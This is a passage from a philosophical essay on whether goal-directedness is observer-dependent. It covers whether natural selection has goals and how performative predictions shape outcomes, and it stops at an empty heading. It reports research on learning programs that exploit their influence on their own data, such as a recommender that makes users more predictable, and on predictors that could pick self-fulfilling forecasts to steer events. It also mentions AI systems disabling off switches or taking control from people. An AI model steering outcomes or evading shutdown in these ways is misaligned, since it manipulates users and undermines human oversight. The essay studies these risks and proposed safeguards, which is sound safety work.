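Each test requires an observer to choose variables, alternatives and rival descriptions, and a sceptic can argue that nothing in the system makes one choice correct. In principle, physics can describe both the ball and the robot completely without mentioning goals. An observer brings in a goal because the full calculation is too hard. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They say that whether to call something an agent or a device depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of description.

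Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model of a system is. In a common design for learning programs, one part, called the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, called the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in this program. The critic's objective is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating from the critic, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. In a coarser model of the same program, they find one agent, which has an incentive to influence the reward. They regard both models as accurate. If the number of goals and their content change with the level of detail, it is hard to see what fact two observers could be disagreeing about.

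Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They object to both behavioural tests and tests of a system's internal workings.

Some of the behavioural objections concern cases where the system's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese in the grid, no path is better than any other, and a mouse pursuing cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. A stone in place of the mouse can't move, so it does as well as any stone could. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice succeeds. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 in all these cases, at least if the observer ignores the route into the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when there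 is no cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so every mouse in the grid counts as equally directed towards cheese. This is true but barely weakens the measure, because the score measures evidence, a grid without cheese provides none, and an experimenter can put the cheese back. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems would be easy to fix.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now or only to claim the cheese for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. Someone can always add another condition to a description of the goal, and the new description will fit the behaviour so far equally well.

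They also argue that the measure fails when several agents interact. If two mice want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Researchers can model such cases with game theory, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical difficulty, since AI systems interact with people and with one another. But it doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

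Their first objection to looking inside a system for goals is that different systems, or even a single system, can pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe trained on some examples may not recognise others. The second is that a goal may depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus whether or not she knows it. They also mention research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, which suggests to them that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

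Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and they infer from this that networks do not encode their goals directly. That is too strong, because the networks had learned to sort different data, and the probes missed a difference that anyone could probably have found by giving the networks some examples to sort. The experiment also used weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues had some success in locating a goal square from a language model's activations.

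### Real patterns

Most of these objections show that observers have to choose how to describe a system, which doesn't mean that their descriptions capture nothing about it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers this doubt with rectangles, each made of 900 black and white dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, producing five black bars, and then added different amounts of random error.

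Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer, because each exception takes about 10 bits to identify and the whole list about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code needs about 730 bits plus the rule. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". An observer can therefore choose which pattern to look for, but that choice doesn't determine whether the pattern will shorten the description.

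Dennett accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same data. He imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one with few. Both get rich by betting on what comes next, though someone who bet on a pattern that wasn't there would not. There may be no reason to call one right and the other wrong, since Jones saves effort and Brown avoids mistakes.

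He then describes a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, so it could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next move. An observer who recognised a chess player could predict the move by looking for a good one, with a small risk of being wrong because stray cells could wreck the machine mid-game. Like Dennett's Martian, the first observer can predict everything but misses a regularity.

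The triangle that changed balloons shows how this answers Rajcic and Søgaard. One observer was almost certain that it was an agent, and another that it was a device. Converting the scores that Orseau and colleagues report to bits shows that describing the triangle's moves takes about 44 bits with agents that can change their goals, 93 with devices and 133 with agents whose goals are fixed. Both observers can do this calculation, and the one who assumed fixed goals should conclude that the assumption was bad, unless somebody finds a device description shorter than 44 bits.

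The same approach reduces the problem of how finely to describe a goal. An experimenter can offer the mouse a different cheese, or let it claim cheese that it can't eat until later, and some descriptions of its goal will then predict its behavior better than others. There will always be some descriptions that the tests so far haven't separated, and perhaps a few that no possible test could. This matters little if they all predict that the system will disable its off switch, but a great deal if their predictions match in every laboratory situation and differ outside the laboratory.

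Dennett's criterion is too lenient to define a goal. "It wants to be at the bottom" describes a ball's path more briefly than a list of its positions does, so by his criterion it also picks out a real pattern. *Real Patterns* gives good reason to think there are facts about which descriptions work, but researchers still need something like a comparison with devices to decide which of those descriptions justify the word "goal".

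### What observer-dependence would do to the dispute

Suppose Rajcic and Søgaard are right in the strongest sense, so that any attribution of a goal is as good as any other. Then critics can't use "natural selection has no goal" as a fact against Bengio. But Bengio's claim that danger requires goals would also fail, even without a counterexample. Whether operators can still switch off an AI system doesn't depend on how anyone describes it, so the danger can't require a condition that an observer can make true or false just by choosing different variables. An engineer who promised to build a system without goals would also have promised nothing definite.

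Rajcic and Søgaard take a more moderate view. They allow that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. They also suggest studying systems in realistic simulations, where people can observe what a system does without first deciding what goals it has, though they acknowledge that such simulations may not match how people will later use AI systems.

On a more moderate version of the view, a statement that a system has a goal is incomplete until someone specifies the actions, the outcomes and the rival descriptions. After that, it is true or false. Bengio and his critics would then be like two people who face each other across a table and disagree about whether a cup is on the left. Neither is mistaken, and they can settle the matter by saying whose left they mean. Bengio could restate his claim to say that an AI system can take control from people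 only if some goal predicts its actions much better than any equally simple description without one. To refute that, a critic would need an equally dangerous system whose actions a short mechanical rule predicted just as well as a goal did.

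## Whether natural selection and other selection processes hold goals

Natural selection is the critics' main example of steering without a goal. Unlike Flint's ball and tree, it can also get around people's efforts to stop it, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. If selection turned out to have a goal, the critics would lose their best example.

### A filter without foresight

Selection happens when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. Suppose one insect in a thousand carries a mutation that protects it from a pesticide, and carriers leave 10% more young than the rest. The ratio of carriers to other insects then grows by 10% each generation. It starts at 1 to 999 and passes 999 to 1 after about 145 generations.

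No step in this process involves foresight. The mutation's frequency in the next generation depends on its current frequency and how many young its carriers raise, and the insects' need for the mutation didn't cause it to arise. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, grants that selection "can only filter". A useful variant will tend to spread if it arises, but nothing ensures that one will. He mentions snails with a parasite that castrates them. A biologist may be able to work out the snails' best defence, but the snails may never evolve it. The snails and the parasite may die out together or coexist indefinitely.

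The process still steers the outcome. Nearly any starting mixture of insects ends up almost entirely protected, and if someone releases a batch of unprotected insects, the carriers' share drops and then climbs again. Selection of this kind meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

### Selection of and selection for

Anyone who thinks that selection has a goal should be able to say what the goal is. This is hard because traits occur together. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so if animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both the pumping and the noise become more common.

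Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, introduced two terms for this in 1984. As Sober (2008) explains in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it reproduce better on average than those without it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes them to reproduce better. In the example, there is selection of thumping, but selection for pumping only.

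Sober illustrates the difference with a toy that contains a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. Large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls start at the top. After a shake, the red balls are still at the top, the yellow ones are in the middle and the green ones have reached the bottom. The toy has selected both green balls and small balls, since they are the same balls. But they got through because they were small, and a small red ball would have got through as well, so there was selection for small size and not for green colour.

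### Mother Nature's reasons

Dennett is the best-known defender of attributing goals to selection. *Nature's Mind* (2005) explains his view with ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, which is a good reason to do it, but the ants only react to a chemical cue and have no concept of death or hygiene. Dennett asks who recognised the reason and answers: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He calls this a free-floating rationale, a reason that explains why a feature exists although nobody ever thought of it.

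In his 1993 article, Dennett argues that biologists who explain what a trait is for and psychologists who explain what an animal wants give the same kind of explanation. He anticipates the objection that an engineer can foresee things and selection can't, and replies that this is a difference of degree. Some engineers are dull and stuck in their habits, and will adopt a good solution if it occurs to them, but it may not. No system responds perfectly to reasons, human beings included, so the imperfections of selection don't disqualify it.

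Dennett is right that engineers are fallible, but even a mediocre engineer can act on a forecast, which selection can't do. An engineer who hears that winters will get colder can add insulation this summer, whereas selection can't thicken a deer population's coats until the deer with thin coats are already leaving fewer young.

Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts behaviour from a desire together with a belief, which may be false. A cat that wants a mouse, for example, may wait at an empty mousehole because it believes a mouse is inside. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects to applying this stance to natural selection because "Mother Nature's beliefs" play no part in explanations of evolution. Nobody explains a trait by saying that selection was misinformed about the climate. Von Bülow agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would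 miss real patterns in evolution, but proposes a simpler stance for describing them. This seems the better choice, because if beliefs never affect the prediction, an observer loses nothing by leaving them out. Selection can then be described as a tendency rather than an agent with a point of view.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan shares Dennett's interest in selection but disagrees with him about what determines nature's purposes. On her reading, Dennett thinks people must interpret those purposes much as they interpret a person's mind, which always leaves some freedom about what the purposes are. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that what selection has selected for is a matter of history. The history may be vague in places, and the evidence for it may be poor, but "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history".

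Millikan also distinguishes being well designed from being clever. Tortoises grow shells and pull their heads in when they are in danger, and this has worked so well that they have outlasted nearly every other fairly large kind of animal. Yet they rely on a few simple tricks and don't need to notice much about their situation. Her point is about animals, but it also applies to selection. The good designs that selection produces are not evidence that the process is clever.

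### Can a mindless process select for one trait and not the other?

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them selection was for. This goes much further than denying that selection has goals.

Sober (2010) sets out Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's reasoning in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. If there was selection for the heart's pumping and not for its thumping, then pumping would have spread without thumping, and thumping would not have spread without pumping. Something has to make such claims about what would have happened true. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think only a mind that cared about one trait and not the other, or laws of nature about which traits selection favours, could do so. Selection has no mind, and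 they think there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances. Being large helps some animals, for example, and being small helps others. They conclude that nothing settles which trait was selected for.

Sober's main reply is that "selection for" describes a cause, and that causes can differ without a mind to distinguish them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves accept that somebody who gets drunk on whisky with ice can find out which ingredient was responsible by trying each one alone. Biologists can do the same with linked traits by disabling each of two genes that always occur together, one at a time, and seeing which change harms the animal's reproduction. The experiment requires a mind, but the causal difference it reveals existed before anybody looked.

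Sober also argues that selection has laws, using Ronald Fisher's 1930 theory of the sex ratio as his example. Suppose a population of 80 males and 20 females has 100 young. Every child has one mother and one father, so the average female has 5 young and the average male 1.25. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren, so there will be selection for producing daughters. This generalisation holds for any randomly mating population with a surplus of males. The advantage depends on circumstances, but that doesn't mean selection has no laws, since the pull of gravity on the Earth also depends on circumstances.

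*On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* similarly argues that differences in reproductive success can select for one of two linked traits and not the other, as a breeder can, but without anyone deliberating.

These replies leave some uncertainty. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books describes the practical difficulty that a trait that seems to confer an advantage may be a side effect of some other inherited property. *The natures of selection* raises a problem of principle for Sober, arguing that no good rule determines which features of a population count as contributing to fitness. If so, there is some choice in how to describe what selection favours, but it is hard to see how that could make a heart's noise as useful as its pumping.

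One objection from Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini matters more to the dispute about goals. They say that whether Sober's toy selects for small balls or large ones depends on what its user wants. A cook sieving flour keeps what falls through, while a prospector panning for gold keeps what stays behind. Sober agrees, and says he stipulated that "the name of the game" was to reach the bottom. He adds that the name of the game is unambiguous in nature, because there is selection for traits that improve survival and reproduction and not for traits that reduce them.

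That answer defends the theory of evolution, but it doesn't give selection a goal. The toy selects for size whether or not anybody wants small balls, and nobody would say the toy wants them. Saying which trait made the difference identifies a cause, so Dennett and his opponents can agree that hearts evolved because they pump blood and still disagree about whether selection had a goal.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

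Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways biologists describe evolution in terms of agents. In the first, they treat an organism as an agent. They might say that a cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy for keeping herbivores away. In the second, they treat selection itself as an agent that chooses among traits.

Okasha accepts the first practice on a condition he calls unity of purpose, according to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. The organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. Some flowering plants only partly meet this condition because they carry mitochondrial genes that make them male-sterile. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed parent, so a plant passes on no fewer copies of those genes when it makes no pollen. It makes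 little sense to attribute the goal of male sterility to the plant, but Okasha thinks one can attribute it to the genes.

Wilson objects that hardly any organism has complete unity of purpose. People often have conflicting aims, and we still treat them as agents. He suggests that unity comes in degrees and, if so, it can't determine so neatly what counts as an agent. That seems right, but it does not affect Okasha's view of selection.

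Okasha is much less favourable to the second practice, treating selection itself as an agent. He finds no general theoretical reason to believe that selection maximises fitness, since the models in which it does rely on assumptions that often fail. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that the practice probably does more harm than good, because it has too often led people to think selection is directed towards a goal. Veit allows that it can help students, and notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

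*Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a later paper by Okasha, describes "as-if" agency as a way of making sense of organisms that leaves open whether they really are agents. Biologists don't usually extend it to the evolutionary process.

Predicting the products of selection by supposing that it pursues reproductive success isn't enough to show that selection has a behavioural goal, because we can often make the same predictions by supposing that each *organism* pursues its own reproductive success. To find out which supposition predicts better, we need a case where their predictions differ.

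### Converging without maximising

A population that plays the prisoner's dilemma is such a case. Individuals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

Suppose that 90% of the population cooperates. The average payoffs are then:

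- for a cooperator, 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7;
- for a defector, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6;
- for the whole population, 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

Defectors have more offspring than cooperators, so they become more common. The cooperators' share falls from 90% to 84% in the next generation, then to 75%, 63% and 48%, and after eight generations it is below 1%. If *p* is the cooperators' share, the population's average payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls whenever *p* falls. So the average payoff falls every generation, from 2.89 towards 1, the payoff when everybody defects.

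In Flint's terms this is a clear optimizing system. Every starting mixture that contains some defectors leads to the same result, and any cooperators added along the way disappear too. This is the opposite of what we would predict if selection were trying to make the population reproduce as well as possible. We can predict it correctly by supposing that each individual tries to have as many offspring as it can, since defecting produces more offspring whatever the other player does. The goal that predicts the outcome therefore belongs to the organisms, in Okasha's as-if sense.

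A mathematician could still name a quantity that rises throughout the process, such as the defectors' share of the population. But this only redescribes the end state, like saying that a rolling ball maximises its closeness to the bottom of the valley. A process can have an attractor without having something to maximise, at least if that means a standard of success that one could state without first finding out where the process ends.

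Fisher proved that selection's direct contribution to average fitness is never negative. This is compatible with the fall in average fitness in the example. If the payoffs stay at 2.7 for cooperators and 4.6 for defectors while the share of cooperators falls from 90% to 84%, the average rises from 2.89 to 3.00. Fisher's theorem covers only this gain. But defectors do well only while there are cooperators to exploit. With fewer cooperators, the payoffs drop to 2.52 and 4.36, and the true average in the new generation is 2.82.

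According to Veit, the biologist Andy Gardner instead thinks the theorem shows that the agent in evolution is the individual organism, whose agenda is to maximise its own fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right that organisms are agents, it doesn't follow that the selection process that produced them is an agent too.

Sex ratios are a less artificial example. Suppose a population has 80 females and 20 males, and each female has 5 young. The hundred animals produce 400 young, and the average male fathers 20 of them. Because sons leave more offspring on average than daughters, selection favours parents who produce more sons until the sexes are about equal. A hundred animals then produce only 250 young. Sober makes the general point that fitter traits can replace less fit ones without raising the population's fitness.

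The outcome of selection also depends on who meets whom. Sober gives a rule for a simpler case, in which an altruist loses an amount *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. Altruists tend to become more common when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* measures how much more likely altruists are than selfish individuals to have an altruistic partner. Something similar holds in the prisoner's dilemma. If 60% of meetings were with an individual of the same type and the rest were random, cooperators would average 2.88 at the start and defectors 2.44. Selection would end with everybody cooperating and averaging 3.

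In both populations, whatever leaves more copies becomes more common. This improves the average in one and ruins it in the other because the pattern of meetings is different. Sometimes selection has no end state that could be mistaken for a goal. If three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, each may rise and fall in turn.

### Whose goal is it?

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, the method Flint's square-root program used. Each step adjusts all of the network's internal numbers at once to lower the loss function, a formula that measures the network's errors. Unlike selection, gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a useful variant to appear, but it is also short-sighted, because each step uses only the slope of the loss function at the numbers' current values.

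Unlike selection, gradient descent has a written objective, the loss function, which somebody chose before training began and could have chosen differently. Reversing its sign would make the same program train the network to be as wrong as possible. Bengio and colleagues have this symmetry in mind when they say that a goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another.

A breeder can favour the smallest animals instead of the largest, but natural selection can't favour leaving fewer copies, because a trait that selection favours is by definition one that causes its bearers to leave more. This is why the criterion of success in nature is unambiguous, as Sober says. It also counts against calling reproduction the goal of selection, because on Bengio's account a preference needs an alternative that the system could have preferred, and selection has none.

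The loss function is a represented goal only in the thin sense that a thermostat's setting is. The program computes how far the network is from the target and reduces the gap. It can't use any other information, so it can't correct for something the engineer cares about that the formula leaves out. Dennett makes a related point about vending machines that reject counterfeit coins. Whether a rejected coin counts as a mistake depends on the purposes of the people who use the machine. The goal in gradient descent is likewise the engineer's, and the trained network may pursue something else, much as humans invented birth control even though natural selection had favored reproduction.

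A process as a whole may have no objective even if each of its parts has a written one. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and each uses the slope of its own payoff to adjust its chance of cooperating. If the other program cooperates with probability *q*, the slope is −(1 + *q*), which is always negative. Both programs therefore move towards defection and end with a payoff of 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both cooperated. This result serves no objective that the two programs share.

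In animal breeding, the goal belongs to the breeder. A farmer who wants large sheep sells the small lambs every spring. On the next farm nobody cares about size, but the small lambs wander off through a gap in the fence. Over the years the sheep on both farms get larger, and someone who looked only at the sheep could not tell which farmer was breeding for size.

The difference would show if circumstances changed. Suppose some small lambs are born with fleeces so thick that they look large and no longer fit through the gap. On the second farm they stay and breed, because the gap selects only for width, and nothing there adjusts when width stops being a good sign of size. The first farmer may be fooled for a season, but can then start weighing the lambs. The farmer can also buy a ram from another flock, or stop breeding for size if large sheep turn out to go lame.

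Natural selection is more like the gap than the farmer, although it is not quite as rigid as the gap. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. An evolving population does something like this over many generations. If dark moths became easier for birds to see, they would become rarer. But the population responds only to differences in reproduction between its members. Suppose the payoff for two defectors fell from 1 to 0.1. Defecting would still beat cooperating, so selection would still end with everybody defecting, and their payoff would be a tenth of what it was.

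Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices gives no clear result for selection, because "whatever leaves more copies becomes more common" is as short as any description in terms of a goal. The same is true of gradient descent, which follows a very simple rule at each step. No short rule would predict the farmer's behavior equally well, because the farmer changes methods.

Natural selection is therefore still a good example of steering without a represented goal. A defender of Bengio's claim can attribute a behavioural goal to it, but this is somewhat strained because it is most useful to attribute such goals to the organisms. The table shows the result under each definition and treats the breeder and the herd as one system.

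| Definition | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Animal breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Yes when it settles on one mixture of types, no when it cycles | Yes, from starting points that converge | Yes, as long as the breeder continues |
| Behavioural goal | Weakly, because goals attributed to organisms predict more | Yes, a lower loss | Yes, the trait the breeder wants |
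| Represented goal | No | Only in the thermostat's thin sense | Yes, in the breeder |
| Preference that breaks a symmetry (Bengio) | No, because it has no opposite | Yes, set by one sign | Yes |
| Agent or device (Orseau) | Borderline | Borderline | Agent |
| Acts differently if consequences change (Kenton) | Over generations, and only for relative reproduction | Yes, if the whole training process counts as the system | Yes |
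| Whose goal it is | Nobody's, or the organisms' in an as-if sense | The engineer's | The breeder's |

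## Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Critics who cite natural selection have to argue by analogy, because it is not an AI system. A forecasting program is a more direct case. Its builders can make it as capable as they like and train it only to be accurate, and it will still change events if people act on its forecasts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. Similarly, traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and forecasts of share prices lead to trades that move the prices.

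### Being right and scoring well

Engineers normally look for the predictor that makes the smallest errors on a fixed dataset. If predictions are performative, the data depend on the predictor, and "best" can mean two things. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor stable if, once people have acted on its forecasts, no other predictor would fit the resulting data better. They call it optimal if it makes the smallest errors when each predictor is judged on the data its own forecasts produce.

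They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is then 62.5%, which equals the true chance. The forecast that minimizes the average squared error is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The error falls slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A forecaster who published 66.7% would be giving up some truth for the forecast's effect on the coin.

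The usual response to changing data is to retrain. The forecaster publishes a figure, sees what happens, fits a new figure to the results and publishes that. Starting from 50%, this gives 60%, 62%, 62.4% and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 62.5%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a stable predictor if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes in the predictor cause small enough changes in the data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) restates the result as convergence to a unique stable predictor under these conditions.

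### A run on the bank

People who panic respond more strongly to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance *p* that a typical small bank will suffer a run next month, and that this makes the true chance 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Depositors mostly ignore low forecasts and panic at high ones. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the true chance once people have read it. Here that means *p* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so the self-consistent forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1.

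If the forecaster starts by publishing 0.6, runs hit 64.8% of the banks, so the next forecast is 0.648. That forecast raises the true chance to about 0.716, and later forecasts rise to 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and 0.998. If the forecaster starts at 0.4, the forecasts fall to 0.352, 0.284 and eventually almost to 0. The forecaster honestly corrects each forecast to fit the evidence, yet the first series ends with every bank failing and the second with none.

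The slope of the curve, 6*p*(1 − *p*), explains why. It is 1.5 at *p* = 0.5, so a forecast one point above the middle leads to a true chance about one and a half points above it, and the gap keeps growing. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small gaps close quickly. The guarantee of a single stable forecast requires that small changes in the predictor have small enough effects. Around the middle their effects are too large, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

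The starting forecast determines whether panic or calm follows, and the process contains no preference for either. Requiring accuracy doesn't add one, since forecasts of 1 and 0 both come exactly true. Like Flint's optimizing systems, the process also recovers from some disturbances. If a regulator forced the forecast down from 0.9 to 0.7, it would climb again, but if the regulator forced it down to 0.45, it would fall to 0.

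### Learners that shift their own data

This forecaster affects its own data but never exploits that effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when a learning program would start to exploit it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions leads to fewer collisions. But a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks could also improve its score by making its users more predictable.

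Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but does not affect what a program learns. The incentive to gain a later benefit is hidden when training scores each prediction only by its immediate error. They designed two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on the incentive if its training revealed it.

In one test, the learner guesses two random numbers scattered around zero, so zero would be the best guess for both if guesses didn't affect the numbers. But a guess above 0.5 for the first number makes the second exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 2 per round, while always guessing just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.25.

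In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to its score now but takes away a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained it to maximize its score in the current round only, so it was supposed to defect.

The experiments used both ordinary training and population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The results depended on the set-up.

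| Training set-up | Did the learner sacrifice its current score for a later benefit? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training on the current round | Almost never |
| Population-based training with many learners | Often, even with copying after every round |
| Gradient training inside an outer loop that maximises total reward over an interval | Yes, but only if the interval was longer than one round |
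| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, on current reward only | In three of five runs, with 80–90% cooperation |

The outer loop measured performance after earlier moves had taken effect, so it favoured learners that had improved their own circumstances. Copying after every round should not have had this effect, because it used only one round's score. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picked up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the benefit. Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without any outer loop. Because the learner mostly repeats its actions, its record of cooperating comes largely from rounds that followed cooperation, which makes cooperation look better than it is.

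Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each action benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every round, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

They then simulated a news service. Showing a user a topic always increased that user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. The recommender was a very small network that learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner but also sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more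 change than the others only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping did not work well here.

Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so it shows only that a training method can amplify them, not how large they would be in a real news service. The simpler tests are more informative about goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gradient-trained learner is a single number that sets how often it defects, so it can't represent the next round or plan to improve it. Nobody rewarded it for changing its circumstances either. Copying the most successful learners was enough to produce learners that changed their circumstances, much as natural selection produces organs without foresight.

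### A unique answer and a hypothetical question

Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that if several predictions would each come true once published, even a purely predictive AI system might be "effectively getting to freely choose which of these self-fulfilling prophecies to provide". They add that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

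Their first precaution is to train the predictor on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the world. They also want every question to have one correct answer, because a hidden agent could use any freedom in the answers to influence events. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible, it is zero divided by zero and has no single correct value. They therefore propose avoiding questions with contradictory assumptions.

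That is sensible, but it doesn't solve the bank problem, which involves no contradiction. If the forecast is 0.6, the probability of a run is 0.648, and any other forecast also leads to exactly one probability. But three forecasts would come true if published, which leaves a choice between them.

Their other remedy, which does address this, is to ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it at once. That question has a single answer that doesn't depend on how people react to it. If 60% of banks would suffer a run without any forecast, the predictor reports 60%, and depositors' reactions give no reason to raise this to 64.8%. They credit an earlier version of the idea to Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 work on safe uses of question-answering AI systems.

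Hypothetical questions can also be more useful than ordinary forecasts. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients with asthma because these patients had been getting more aggressive care. Doctors who relaxed the treatment because of that forecast could make it false. It would be more useful for them to ask how the patients would fare with less care.

A hypothetical question removes the predictor's choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, but people still read the answer, and this can change the outcome. Publishing the 60% forecast raises the true chance to 64.8%. If the answer is 3%, publishing it lowers the true chance to about 0.26%, so the forecast overstates the danger more than tenfold. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes the general point that a forecast for a world without the system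 does not minimise errors once people use the system.

Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing an answer would do harm. They also warn that a hypothetical situation contradicting the training data would bring back the problem of undefined probabilities.

### Moving the choice out of the predictor

Bengio and colleagues take a different approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, their paper of July 2026. They no longer need to pretend that nobody reads the forecasts. The predictor answers questions about what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and a separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number *q* that satisfies

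*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate of the chance of an event *y* in a situation *x*. "Do" marks publication as an intervention, so that the predictor works out its effects instead of treating it as a clue about the past. If several numbers satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. If none does, it can choose the number that comes closest. A guardrail also withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if the system stayed silent.

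In the bank example, the scaffold would find forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a rule against causing runs would select 0. That choice is easy to accept because nobody wants a run. It is harder in an election where a forecast that a candidate will win 45% of the vote would come true, but so would a forecast of 55%. Any rule for choosing between them would favour a side, and withholding the forecast could also affect the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail assumes silence is the cautious option.

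They still have to show that the predictor itself doesn't choose its answers for their effects. They trace such implicit agency to two features of current training. Systems that imitate human writing may pick up human drives, and systems rewarded for pleasing human raters learn to produce outputs that affect people in particular ways. To address the first, they propose labeling most training text as something a particular source said, so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements instead of continuing them. Consequence invariance is meant to address the second.

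### What consequence invariance rules out

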